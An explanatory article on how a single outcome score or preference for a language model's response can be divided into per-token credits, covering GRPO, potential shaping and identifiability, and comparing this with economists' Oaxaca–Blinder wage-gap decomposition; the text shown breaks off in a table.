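# Why one outcome judgment fits many per-step credits in language model training

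## What does an outcome judgment tell a training algorithm?

In language model training, credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a response contributed to the overall result. A person or an automatic checker gives the finished response a single outcome judgment, which is either a score or a preference between it and another response to the same prompt. But the training algorithm can only change the model one small choice at a time, and a long piece of mathematical reasoning contains tens of thousands of choices. The algorithm therefore has to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage each one.

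An outcome judgment sets the total credit for a response but not how to divide it among the steps, so many divisions fit the same judgment. Economists argued for decades over the same kind of problem when they tried to divide the wage gap between two groups of workers among its causes.

### Text generation as a tree

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It starts from a prompt and repeatedly picks a token based on the text so far, adding each one to the end, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The prompt and the tokens generated so far are together called the prefix. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The prefix is the state and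 the next token is the action. The new state is the old one with the token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token.

All the possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root, a branch for each possible next token, and a complete response at each leaf. Generating a response means following a path from the root to a leaf. Exactly one path leads to each prefix, because the prefix contains all the tokens chosen so far, in order. This differs from chess, where two different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

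A tree of four responses is enough for most of what follows. Suppose every response has two tokens, and the first is A or B and the second is C or D. A checker gives BD a score of 1 and gives AC, AD and BC a score of 0. Picking D after A and picking D after B are separate choices, so the model can learn to do one often and the other rarely.

The tree is a good description of a single written answer, even though feeding a prefix back into a model does not exactly restore the internal state the model was in when it generated the text. For some other systems, the tree is an idealization. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, points out that a model acting as an agent also receives text from web pages and tools, whose behavior can depend on things the prefix does not contain.

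### Scores and preferences

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token after every prefix. A language model is a policy, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. A model that picks each token in the small tree with probability one half produces BD a quarter of the time.

An outcome score is a number for a whole response. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests, and return 1 or 0. Such scores are easy to produce in bulk. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, however, that which reasoning step caused the success or failure cannot be determined from the score.

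For an essay or a piece of advice there is usually no such program, and developers ask people to compare responses instead. The Bradley–Terry model connects the comparisons to scores. It assumes that each response y has a score s(y), and that the probability of a person preferring y to another response y′ is a logistic function of the difference:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(y′) − s(y)))

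Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95 percent. If the scores in the small tree described a person's taste, that person would choose BD over AC about 73 percent of the time and would be indifferent between AC and AD. Since only the difference in scores enters the formula, adding the same amount, called a prompt constant, to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model with a reward for each token, and there too only each response's total reward enters the formula.

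### From the judgment to the update

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons in two stages. In the first, developers train a reward model to predict the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard reward model as a language model with one extra layer, which computes a single number from the internal representation of the last token. To produce the training data, people rank several responses to a prompt, typically four to nine according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), and developers break each ranking into pairs.

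Then the policy generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective has a second part, a penalty for leaving the reference policy, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage:

average score − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference policy)

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how much it costs. This penalty splits by token without any difficulty, since it is a sum of logarithms of probability ratios, one for each token. The score does not split in that way. In the usual implementation, Rafailov and colleagues explain, each token carries its own share of the penalty, while the score arrives at the last token only. They find this odd: the reward treats the whole response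 as one action, yet the optimization runs token by token. (Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

When a program can check the answers, developers often use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the policy generates a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments. The algorithm scores each response, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then multiplies the update for every token in a response by that response's result. A correct response in a group with many failures gets a large positive number, so the update makes both its filler words and its decisive step more likely.

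Liu and colleagues explain why many developers drop the penalty in this setting. A learned reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it saw in training, so the policy must stay close to that text, but a rule that checks the final answer has no such limit. They also found that GRPO's normalization distorts the balance between responses. The original version divides each response's update by its length, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as strongly as each token in a wrong answer of 100, and the model drifts toward long wrong answers. It also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always answered right or nearly always answered wrong. Several variants of GRPO fix these faults, but as *λ-GRPO* (2025) shows for two of the best known, they change only how much weight a whole response gets, and still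 weight every token within a response equally.

Current training on long tasks also works this way. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training tool-calling models with a task-specific checker that supplies the only positive reward, at the end of each attempt. The algorithm spreads this reward over every token of the attempt. The developers add one local signal, a penalty of 0.05 on the tokens of any step whose tool call produced an error.

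### Prefix value and advantage

The prefix value is the expected outcome score if a stated policy continues the response from a given prefix. The idea comes from reinforcement learning and long predates language models. In the small tree from earlier, suppose the policy picks each token with probability 1/2. The value at the prompt is 1/4, since one response in four succeeds. After A the value is 0, because no continuation can succeed, and after B it is 1/2.

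The advantage of a token is the expected score after the token minus the expected score before it. B has an advantage of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and A has −1/4. After B, the advantage of D is 1/2 and that of C is −1/2. After A, both C and D have an advantage of zero. These advantages depend on the policy, so a model that picked D more often after B would have different ones.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of RLHF, trains a second network to estimate prefix values. *DeepSeekMath* drops this network because it is typically about as large as the policy and because, with a reward at the last token only, it is hard to train it to be accurate at every token. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. Papers on GRPO still call the normalized score an "advantage", although it is one number for the whole response and contains no estimate of the value of each prefix.

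### Credit is not the same as gradient weight

People use the word "credit" for two quantities, per-step credit and gradient weight. Per-step credit is a reward for each token or reasoning step, and these rewards sum to the outcome score, plus or minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Gradient weight is used to update the model. For each token in a response, the algorithm computes the change in the model's parameters that would make that token more likely after its prefix, multiplies this change by the token's gradient weight, and adds up the results. Wang and colleagues call this weight the gradient coefficient.

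The standard rule for turning credit into weight comes from the policy gradient, the formula for how the expected score changes with the model's parameters. Each token's weight is the sum of the credit from its own position onward. Earlier credit drops out because a token cannot change rewards that were already settled when the model picked it. That credit therefore multiplies the push toward every possible next token by the same number, and the pushes cancel on average because the tokens' probabilities always add up to 1. For the same reason, an algorithm can subtract from a token's weight any amount that depends only on the prefix. Algorithms usually subtract the value of the prefix, because this makes the updates less noisy.

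In a two-token response with outcome score R, terminal credit gives the whole score to the last token, so the credits are 0 and R. The first token's weight is 0 + R = R, and the second token's weight is also R, as if the algorithm had weighted the whole response by R. The table compares terminal credit with two other ways of dividing the same score.

| Division of the score | Credit, first token | Credit, second token | Weight, first token | Weight, second token |
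|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal credit | 0 | R | R | R |
| Equal halves | R/2 | R/2 | R | R/2 |
| All to the first token | R | 0 | R | 0 |

The tokens get equal weights when the last token receives all the credit, not when the credit is split equally. In the lower two rows, the first token's credit depends on R, and therefore on the second token. That credit was not settled when the model picked the second token, so leaving it out of the second token's weight, as the rule does, can change the average update.

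For terminal credit to match equal weight, later rewards must also count in full. Reinforcement learning often discounts them. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the first token's weight under terminal credit would be 0.9R. Lambert notes that implementations of RLHF usually set the factor to 1 so that every token counts as part of the same action.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, call the practice of rewarding only the last token the "Zero-Reward Assumption", and derive from it the equal weighting of tokens in GRPO and two related algorithms. They find the assumption implausible as a description of where the quality of a response lies, since a reader can usually grasp the core of an answer well before its last word. But the policy gradient gives every token the same weight when the score comes at the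 end, so an algorithm can use equal weights without assuming that the last token alone determined the quality of the response, or that all tokens contributed equally to it.

### Why people want finer credit

One complaint against equal weighting is that it can penalize a correct choice in a failed response. If a GRPO group contains each of the four small responses once, the average score is 1/4. Before dividing by the standard deviation, BD therefore has a weight of 3/4 and the others have −1/4. The token B in BC gets a weight of −1/4, although B was the right choice and C was the mistake.

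Over the whole group this evens out. B gets 3/4 from BD and −1/4 from BC, which averages to 1/4, its advantage. The unfair penalty is noise rather than a systematic error, and with enough samples the update distinguishes B from A, but the number of samples needed is a problem when responses are long. According to Zhang, responses to grade-school problems run to about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on a hard mathematics competition. In one set-up on a software engineering benchmark, agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If a wrong tool call on the third turn makes such a task fail, dozens of sound actions after it get the same penalty. Zhang judges equal weighting crude but workable for shorter responses, and much less informative for long agent tasks.

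One remedy is to find the first mistake in an incorrect solution, which a teacher model does in *Cliff* (2026). The tokens before the mistake get a higher weight than the tokens from the mistake onward, which keep the negative weight of the failed response. Finding the mistake is not enough if the algorithm then reduces that information to one score. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that gives a wrong solution a higher reward when a larger fraction of its steps is correct. Because the reward still goes to the last token, every token ends up with the same weight, whether or not its step was correct. Both methods rely on a second model's assessments of individual steps, which the outcome judgment did not contain.

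Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published from January 2024 through July 2026. Of these, 56 propose a credit assignment method, and 13 supply something closely related, such as a way of cutting responses into segments. Of the 56 methods, 21 deal with reasoning in a single response, 31 with agents or a mixture of the two, and 4 with several agents working together. The methods assign credit at different levels, from single tokens through segments and turns to whole agents. Some compute it by generating many continuations from a prefix and averaging their scores, or by training a network to predict the result. Others have a language model criticize each step, measure how much information a step adds, or use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Zhang warns against treating the results as one quantity, because predicting success is different from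 causally contributing to it.

The disagreement appears even in the smallest possible case. The response BD scored 1, and both of its steps were necessary, since BC and AD each score 0. B made success possible, and D then made it certain. The checker has already scored all four responses, so no further outcome can settle how much of the 1 belongs to B and how much to D.

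## How many per-token credits fit the same judgments?

If the token B gets a credit of b, D after B must get 1 − b and C after B must get −b, so that the credits add up to the scores of 1 for BD and 0 for BC. The four scores put no limit on b. It can be 0, 1/2 or −1000, as long as the credits for C and D after B are adjusted to match. A's credit can likewise be any number, chosen independently of b.

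Larger trees also allow many credits that fit the same outcome scores, and these credits are related in a simple way. For most of what follows, "credit" means prefix credit, where the number for a token depends only on that token and the tokens before it. Let h be a prefix, ha the longer prefix after adding token a, and c(h, a) the credit for that step. A credit fits the outcome scores if, for every complete response, the credits along the path add up to the response's score.

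### Potential shaping

The relation between these credits comes from work on a practical problem in reinforcement learning, which is how to give a learner extra rewards as hints without changing which behavior is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can safely add a reward equal to the change in some function of the state. The function is called a potential, and adding such a reward is potential shaping. With prefixes as states and no discounting, it turns a credit c into a new credit c′:

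c′(h, a) = c(h, a) + Φ(ha) − Φ(h)

The potential Φ can assign any number to any unfinished prefix. When the credits of a whole response are added up, each potential in the middle enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all that remains is the potential of the complete response minus the potential of the prompt. If both are zero, the total does not change. (Whether shaping changes what a model learns in practice is a separate matter.)

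The potential should be set to zero wherever an episode stops, so that shaping does not change which ending the learner prefers. For a language model, this includes responses that hit the length limit as well as those that end with an end marker. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the problem with two final states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, a learner arriving from a state of potential zero gets 110 for the good ending and 1,000 for the bad one, so it learns to prefer the bad one. An earlier proposal was to drop the shaping reward on the last step, but the potentials one step earlier can cause the same problem.

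### Every division is a shaping of every other

Shaping with zero potential at both ends preserves every total. In a token tree, the converse is also true and has a short proof. Any change to the per-token credits that preserves every total is shaping of this kind.

**Claim.** Let c and c′ be two prefix credits with the same total on every complete response to a prompt. Then c′ is a potential shaping of c, by a potential that is zero at the prompt and at every complete response.

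**Proof.** Follow the path from the prompt to a prefix h, add up the differences c′ − c along the way, and call the sum Φ(h). Only one path leads to h, so this gives one number for each prefix. At the prompt the sum is empty, so Φ is zero there. At a complete response, the sum is the total of c′ minus the total of c, which is zero by assumption. Finally, the path to ha is the path to h plus one step, so Φ(ha) − Φ(h) = c′(h, a) − c(h, a). Rearranging this gives the shaping formula. ∎

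This is the only potential that starts at zero and satisfies the formula, because it fixes the potential's value after one token, then after two, and so on down the tree.

Terminal credit fits the judgments, so every other credit that fits is a shaping of it. If c is terminal credit, then Φ(h) at an unfinished prefix h is the total credit c′ has assigned by the time the response reaches h. Each way of dividing the score is therefore a running total that starts at zero, can change in any way in between, and ends at the outcome score. Under terminal credit, the total stays at zero until the last token.

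Some papers assume that the score of a response can be split among its tokens, and *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) states this as a formal assumption. Such a split always exists, because terminal credit provides one by assigning the whole score to the last token. An assumption is needed only to claim that a particular split is the right one.

In a parallel from physics, the work needed to lift a weight against gravity depends on the starting and finishing heights, not on the route, so physicists can describe gravity with a potential. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the parallel exact for discounted rewards. It proves that if a reward gives the same total along every infinite path from a given starting state, it consists entirely of potential shaping. The difference between two equally well-fitting credits is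 a reward of this kind, because it adds up to zero along every response. The paper also gives a rule that picks a single reward from each family of shaped versions. This normalization is useful for comparing reward functions, but it does not depend on any further evidence about which reward is the true one.

### Three credits for the small tree

In the four-response example, the potential has two free values, one at A and one at B. The table shows three choices. Terminal credit sets both to 0. Early credit sets the potential to 0 at A and 1 at B. The third credit uses arbitrary values, 5 at A and −2 at B.

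| | Terminal credit | Early credit | Arbitrary credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| C after A | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| D after A | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| C after B | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| D after B | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total for AC** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for AD** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for BC** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for BD** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Read as explanations, the columns give three different accounts. In the first, D was entirely responsible for the success. In the second, B solved the problem, and C then undid the solution in the failed response BC. In the third, A was an excellent opening and both continuations ruined it, even though no response beginning with A succeeds.

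All three columns have the same totals, so they give the same preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model. BD has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred to each of the other responses, and any two of the others are equally likely to be preferred. Any set of recorded comparisons is therefore equally likely under each column, so no statistical fit can favor one over the others.

In every column, the credit for D after B is 1 more than the credit for C after B. The judgments determine this difference because both tokens finish a response from the same prefix. More generally, the judgments determine the difference in total credit between two completions of the same prefix, but not the total credit of the prefix itself.

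### Adding a prompt constant

A slightly wider range of per-token credits fits preferences than fits scores, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the preferences. For example, the advantages worked out earlier for the small tree add up to 3/4 for BD and −1/4 for the other three responses, which is the original score minus 1/4 in each case. Used as rewards, these advantages therefore fit the preferences as well as the three columns do.

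The proof needs only one change. The accumulated difference now equals the same constant, instead of zero, at every complete response. Subtracting that constant from the potential everywhere makes the potential zero at complete responses again and moves the constant to the prompt.

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a credit of this kind in training. It applies an ordinary reward model to every prefix, not only to the complete response, and credits each token with the change in score when that token is added. In the paper's example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the reward model gives an answer beginning with "Yes" a score of 0.8. Terminal credit puts the whole 0.8 on the end marker, while RED gives the largest share to "Yes". The intermediate scores cancel when the credits are summed, so the total is the response's score minus the score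 of the prompt alone, which is the same for every response to that prompt. Li and colleagues also mix the two credits in adjustable proportions, and every mixture fits the same preferences.

The RED credits have been called non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on more than the current state and action, because each one involves both the current prefix and the one before. In a token tree, though, the longer prefix contains the shorter one, so each credit depends only on the current state and action. RED is a prefix credit whose potential is the reward model's score.

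Unlike a prompt constant, a constant added to every token changes the preference between responses of different lengths. A bonus of 0.01 per token adds 1 to a response of 100 tokens and 2 to a response of 200. If people compared only pieces of equal length, the bonus would cancel and nobody could detect it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that in tasks of variable length, two rewards that differ by a constant per step can give identical preference probabilities for such pieces and still favor different behavior.

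### How many free numbers there are

In the proof, the potential is zero at the prompt and at the complete responses, and can take any value everywhere else. A credit that fits the scores therefore has one free number for each unfinished prefix below the prompt. The small tree has two such prefixes, A and B.

Counting equations gives the same answer. The tree has six steps, so a prefix credit is six numbers, and the four responses give four equations. Each response's last-token credit appears in only one equation, so the equations are independent and leave two of the six numbers free. If only preferences are available, the prompt constant is a third free number.

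The number of unfinished prefixes grows quickly with length. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and every response is three tokens long, there are 50,000 unfinished prefixes after one token and 2.5 billion after two.

Taken alone, a response of T tokens has T credits and one equation, so T − 1 of the credits are free. A 500-token solution to a grade-school problem leaves 499 free numbers, which are the potentials at its 499 unfinished prefixes. Responses that begin with the same tokens share the potentials at those prefixes, so a choice made for the opening of one response applies to every response with that opening.

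### What comparisons of complete responses determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) studies the general question of what different kinds of feedback reveal about a reward function. It treats each kind of feedback as a function that takes a reward function as input and outputs the data that reward would generate with unlimited sampling. This divides all possible reward functions into groups that share the same output. Feedback can identify the group that contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is.

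They also describe the purpose of learning the reward as a function from rewards to results. Feedback is sufficient for a purpose if all the rewards in each group lead to the same result. The three columns of the table belong to one group, and any of them can be used to predict which response a person will prefer. But they give 0, 1 and −2 for how much B contributed, so the feedback is not sufficient for reporting B's contribution.

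Their Theorem 3.9 covers comparisons between complete trajectories, which here are complete responses. It assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a known factor for how sharply their choices depend on the scores. Such comparisons determine the reward up to potential shaping, where the potential has the same constant value at every starting state, and up to arbitrary changes on steps that can never occur. The proof picks one trajectory as a reference. The odds of preferring another trajectory to it give the difference between their totals, but no comparison gives the reference's own total, so the constant remains unknown. If a checker reports the exact totals, a companion theorem gives the same result with the constant set to zero.

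The theorem does not quite cover usual language model training, because Skalse and colleagues work with infinite trajectories and a discount factor below 1. They can represent the end of a response as a state that repeats forever with zero reward. But RLHF usually does not discount, and their proof divides by powers of the discount factor and relies on it to make infinite sums converge. The direct proof for a token tree needs neither discounting nor infinite sums.

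The two proofs also construct the potential differently. Skalse and colleagues take the difference between the returns that the two rewards give from a state onward. They show that this difference is the same for every continuation, an argument that also works when several paths lead to one state. The direct proof uses the difference between the amounts that the two credits have assigned so far. When the credits' overall totals agree and there is no discounting, both methods give the same number, because a credit that has assigned 3 more than another so far must assign 3 less from then on.

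In their setting, people can also compare trajectories with different starting points, so the same constant must apply to all of them. But reward-model training compares only responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

Skalse and colleagues also consider rewards that depend only on the state and the action. These rewards still allow every potential shaping if the action fully determines the next state, as in a token tree. But when an agent calls a search tool, it doesn't yet know the reply, so a credit for the call alone cannot include the potential of a prefix that contains the reply. That part of the credit can be assigned only once the reply arrives.

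### Why more data does not help

Suppose 400 people compare BD with AC, and 73 percent prefer BD. The estimated difference between the two totals is about 1, with a standard error of about 0.11. With 40,000 people, the standard error falls to about 0.011, but the credit of B can still be any number. Comparing other pairs does not change this, because every comparison of complete responses depends only on their totals.

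Further processing of the judgments cannot narrow down the credits either. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from a source of feedback is at least as ambiguous as the source. An algorithm that turns outcome judgments into one credit per token must therefore select among the possible credits using some rule or bias of its own.

In RED, the choice among credits that fit the same judgments can depend on how the reward model generalizes from finished to unfinished text. Developers train the model on complete responses, but RED uses its scores for unfinished prefixes, for which the training data contain no judgments. Two reward models could give the same score to every complete response, and so make the same predictions about every possible comparison, but produce different RED credits for "Yes".

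Researchers have long known of a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward. In their setting, observing behavior in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) first works out which rewards produce the same comparisons, then examines what can be guaranteed despite this ambiguity.

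Three other problems with preference data are easy to confuse with this one. The simplest is a small sample, because more comparisons reduce the error in the totals, as in the example above.

The number of credits that fit also depends on noise, meaning the inconsistency in people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, inconsistent judges reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. A judge who never errs picks BD over AC whether its lead is 1 or 100, so the choices show only the order of the totals. An inconsistent judge picks the worse response less often as the lead grows, so the frequency of those picks shows the size of the lead. Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons leave more rewards possible than noisy ones do, though they add that the benefit of noise depends heavily on its exact form.

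The third problem is a wrong model of how people judge. If readers reward length or a confident tone, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula may count those preferences as quality, and the inferred totals will be wrong however much data there is. A better model can correct the totals without determining how to divide them among tokens. One alternative, the regret model, assumes that people judge behavior by how far it falls short of the best available. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* describes it as better at identifying rewards than the usual model based on sums. This advantage disappears for complete responses to one prompt, because both are measured against the same best score. That score cancels in the comparison, leaving only the difference in their totals. Comparisons of unfinished fragments can reveal more than comparisons of complete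 responses.

### Credits that depend on what came later

So far, a token's credit could depend only on the text up to that token. Many methods instead divide the score after the response is finished, using the whole text. With this hindsight credit, the same token after the same prefix can receive different amounts in different responses.

Splitting the score equally between the two tokens is a simple example. The token B gets 1/2 in BD but 0 in BC, because the score of BC is 0. The step from the prompt to B therefore has no single value, so this credit is not a reward on the token tree. It still adds up to the right score for every response.

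Hindsight credits form a much wider class because each response's score can be divided independently, even among responses with the same opening. The small tree has four responses, each with two credits and one equation, which leaves four free numbers, compared with two for prefix credit. For the three-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000, hindsight credit has 250 trillion free numbers, compared with about 2.5 billion for prefix credit. Within a single response, two hindsight credits with the same total still differ by the change in a running balance, but each response needs its own balance.

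*S2T-RLHF* (2026), a current example, gives each sentence a nonnegative share of the score. The shares add up to 1 over the whole response, so a sentence's share can shrink when a later sentence gets a larger one. The method then divides each sentence's share among its tokens in the same way. It uses these shares to scale the advantage of the whole response, so they act as gradient weights in the update rather than as separate rewards.

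Both kinds of credit appear in *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), which predates the use of reinforcement learning on today's language models. *RUDDER* trains a network to predict an episode's total reward, then divides that total among the steps according to what each contributed to the prediction. One way to measure a step's contribution is to predict the total after every step and take the difference between successive predictions. If each prediction uses only the steps so far, the difference is a prefix credit, and Zhang traces RED back to this idea. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also consider integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, two techniques for explaining a neural network's output. These use information from later in the sequence, so they produce hindsight credits. *RUDDER* allows both kinds because it requires only that the credits preserve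 each episode's total. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer the differences, partly because the other credits tend to vary widely from episode to episode.

Averaging a hindsight credit over everything that could follow gives a prefix credit with one number per step, but it can change the totals. Under the equal split, with each token picked at random, B gets 1/2 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1/4. D after B keeps its 1/2, and every other credit is 0. BD now adds up to 3/4 and BC to 1/4. BD's lead over BC falls from 1 to 1/2, which lowers the predicted chance of preferring BD from 73 percent to 62 percent, so the averaged credit no longer fits the same judgments as the original.

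## How did economists handle the same problem in dividing a wage gap?

When one group of workers earns more on average than another and also has more schooling, part of the pay gap may come from the extra schooling, and part from employers paying the two groups differently for the same schooling. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a method for measuring the two parts. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition is now a standard tool of labor economics. Economists dispute only how to divide the gap, because the total is the difference between two averages.

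### Dividing a gap of 12

The method fits a separate pay equation to each group by regression. In the simplest case, the equations have an intercept and one characteristic.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pay equation | 10 + 1 × years of schooling | 8 + 2 × years of schooling |
| Average schooling | 10 years | 12 years |
| Average pay | 20 | 32 |

To divide the gap of 12, an economist calculates an unobserved average, which is what B's workers would earn under A's pay equation. With 12 years of schooling, they would earn 10 + 12 = 22. The step from A's average of 20 to 22 comes from schooling alone, because both figures use A's equation. The step from 22 to B's average of 32 comes from the pay equation alone, because both figures use 12 years of schooling. Economists call the first step, 2, the explained part of the gap and the second, 10, the unexplained part.

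The unexplained part, which some studies call "discrimination", also includes the effects of any differences between workers that are missing from the data. The explained part can include the effects of discrimination too. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, point out that people who expect unfair pay may invest differently in education, in which case the difference in schooling partly results from how employers treat the groups. They regard decomposition as a form of accounting that can show which factors are large but usually cannot establish causes.

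### The choice of reference group

The economist could equally have calculated what A's workers would earn under B's equation, which is 8 + 2 × 10 = 28. The pay equation then accounts for the increase of 8 from 20 to 28, and schooling accounts for the increase of 4 from 28 to 32. Schooling therefore explains either 2 or 4 of the gap, depending on whose pay rates the economist uses to value the two extra years. Economists call this the index number problem.

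The two answers differ by 2, which is two extra years of schooling times one extra unit of pay for each year. This amount exists only because the groups differ in both schooling and pay per year of schooling. A three-part version of the method separates it as an interaction, splitting the gap of 12 into 2 for schooling, 8 for the pay equation and 2 for the interaction. Giesecke and Jann (2024), in *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences*, interpret a positive interaction as a double disadvantage, because the lower-paid group has less schooling and is also paid less for each year of it.

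Other economists have looked for a neutral set of pay rates. One proposal averages the two groups' rates, which here gives 1.5 per year, so schooling explains 3. Another weights the average by group size. A third fits one equation to all workers together, but this can overstate the explained part. If men have more experience than women and also earn more at every level of experience, leaving sex out of the equation makes some of the difference between the sexes look like a reward for experience. Adding an indicator for sex removes this bias.

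The choice of pay rates can change how much of the gap is explained in real data. In German survey data from 2015, Giesecke and Jann find a gap of 0.205 between the average log wages of men and women, meaning men earn about 23 percent more. Differences in schooling and experience explain 0.090 of it at men's pay rates and 0.074 at women's. In an American example from Fortin and colleagues, the gap is 0.233. At men's rates, 0.036 is unexplained, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With a common equation that includes an indicator for sex, the unexplained part is 0.092, which is clearly different from zero.

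Fortin and colleagues conclude that choosing a reference group means choosing a meaningful question, and that "there will be no right answer." In their example of union and non-union workers, applying non-union pay rates to union members measures how much they gain from union pay, while applying union rates to non-union workers measures how much those workers would gain from it. Neither calculation shows what wages would be without unions, because non-union pay would probably change too.

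Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested whether the choice of reference group can change the sign of a result as well as its size. They compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care in 139 subsets of one hospital dataset. With linear regression, the sign of the explained or unexplained part of the gap depended on the reference group in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a transformer model trained in advance to make predictions from tables, it did in 76. Many of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5 percent level.

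In the subset of patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences in condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this gap when women were the reference group and −0.7 points when men were. The second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the example is better evidence that changing the reference group can make a finding disappear than that it can reverse one.

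Quintero and colleagues prove that reversals occur even when the analyst knows both populations exactly, so a larger sample does not remove the problem. After they put the characteristics on a common scale, the explained part changes sign in half of all possible combinations of pay rates. They assume that the two groups' rates are unrelated, so the effects point in opposite directions half the time. Real groups tend to resemble each other, and with linear regression the explained part reversed in only 11 of the 139 hospital subsets. Quintero and colleagues see no general way to choose between the references and recommend that analysts always report both.

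### The zero point of schooling

Suppose the economist chooses A's pay rates, so that 2 is explained and 10 is unexplained. A journalist might then ask how much of the 10 comes from the difference in pay per year of schooling and how much from the difference in intercepts. B's intercept is 2 lower, and B's workers get 1 more for each of their 12 years of schooling, so the intercept contributes −2 and pay per year of schooling contributes 12.

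The economist could instead record schooling as years above 8, perhaps because everyone has to attend school for that long. A worker with 12 years of schooling then has a recorded value of 4. The equations become 18 + 1 × years above 8 for A and 24 + 2 × years above 8 for B. Every worker's predicted pay is the same as before, but the intercept now accounts for 6 of the gap and schooling for 4.

| Schooling counted from | Equation for A | Equation for B | Intercept part | Schooling part | Unexplained total |
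|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10 + 1x | 8 + 2x | −2 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 years | 12 + 1x | 12 + 2x | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 years | 18 + 1x | 24 + 2x | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 12 years | 22 + 1x | 32 + 2x | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Counting schooling from k years adds k to the intercept part and subtracts k from the schooling part. No data on pay can determine k, because k does not affect anyone's predicted pay. Potential shaping changes token credits in the same way when it adds an amount to one step and subtracts it from a later one.

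The German data show how large the effect can be. When Giesecke and Jann count schooling from zero, it accounts for 0.052 of the unexplained gap and the intercept for 0.026. When they count it from the average of 12.8 years, schooling accounts for less than 0.001 and the intercept for 0.077. A reader of the first result might conclude that employers reward men's education more generously, while a reader of the second would see almost no sign of it. (Neither schooling figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the shift between them is pure arithmetic and would occur with any amount of data.)

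The same difficulty arises with categories such as industry or occupation. A regression cannot estimate an intercept and a separate coefficient for every category, so the analyst omits one category and measures the others relative to it. Oaxaca and Ransom (1999), in *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, showed that the contribution of a set of categories to the unexplained part of the wage gap depends on which one the analyst omits. The choice does not affect the set's contribution to the explained part or the overall division into explained and unexplained parts. Oaxaca and Ransom noted a similar problem with continuous variables such as years of schooling, though they thought it less likely to cause trouble in practice.

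### Yun's average and the case against it

In *A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, Yun (2003) proposed repeating the calculation with each category omitted in turn and averaging the results. In Yun's example, pay depends only on three categories, and the unexplained part of the gap is 0.27 in log wages.

| Part of the unexplained gap | Category 1 omitted | Category 2 omitted | Category 3 omitted | Average |
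|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
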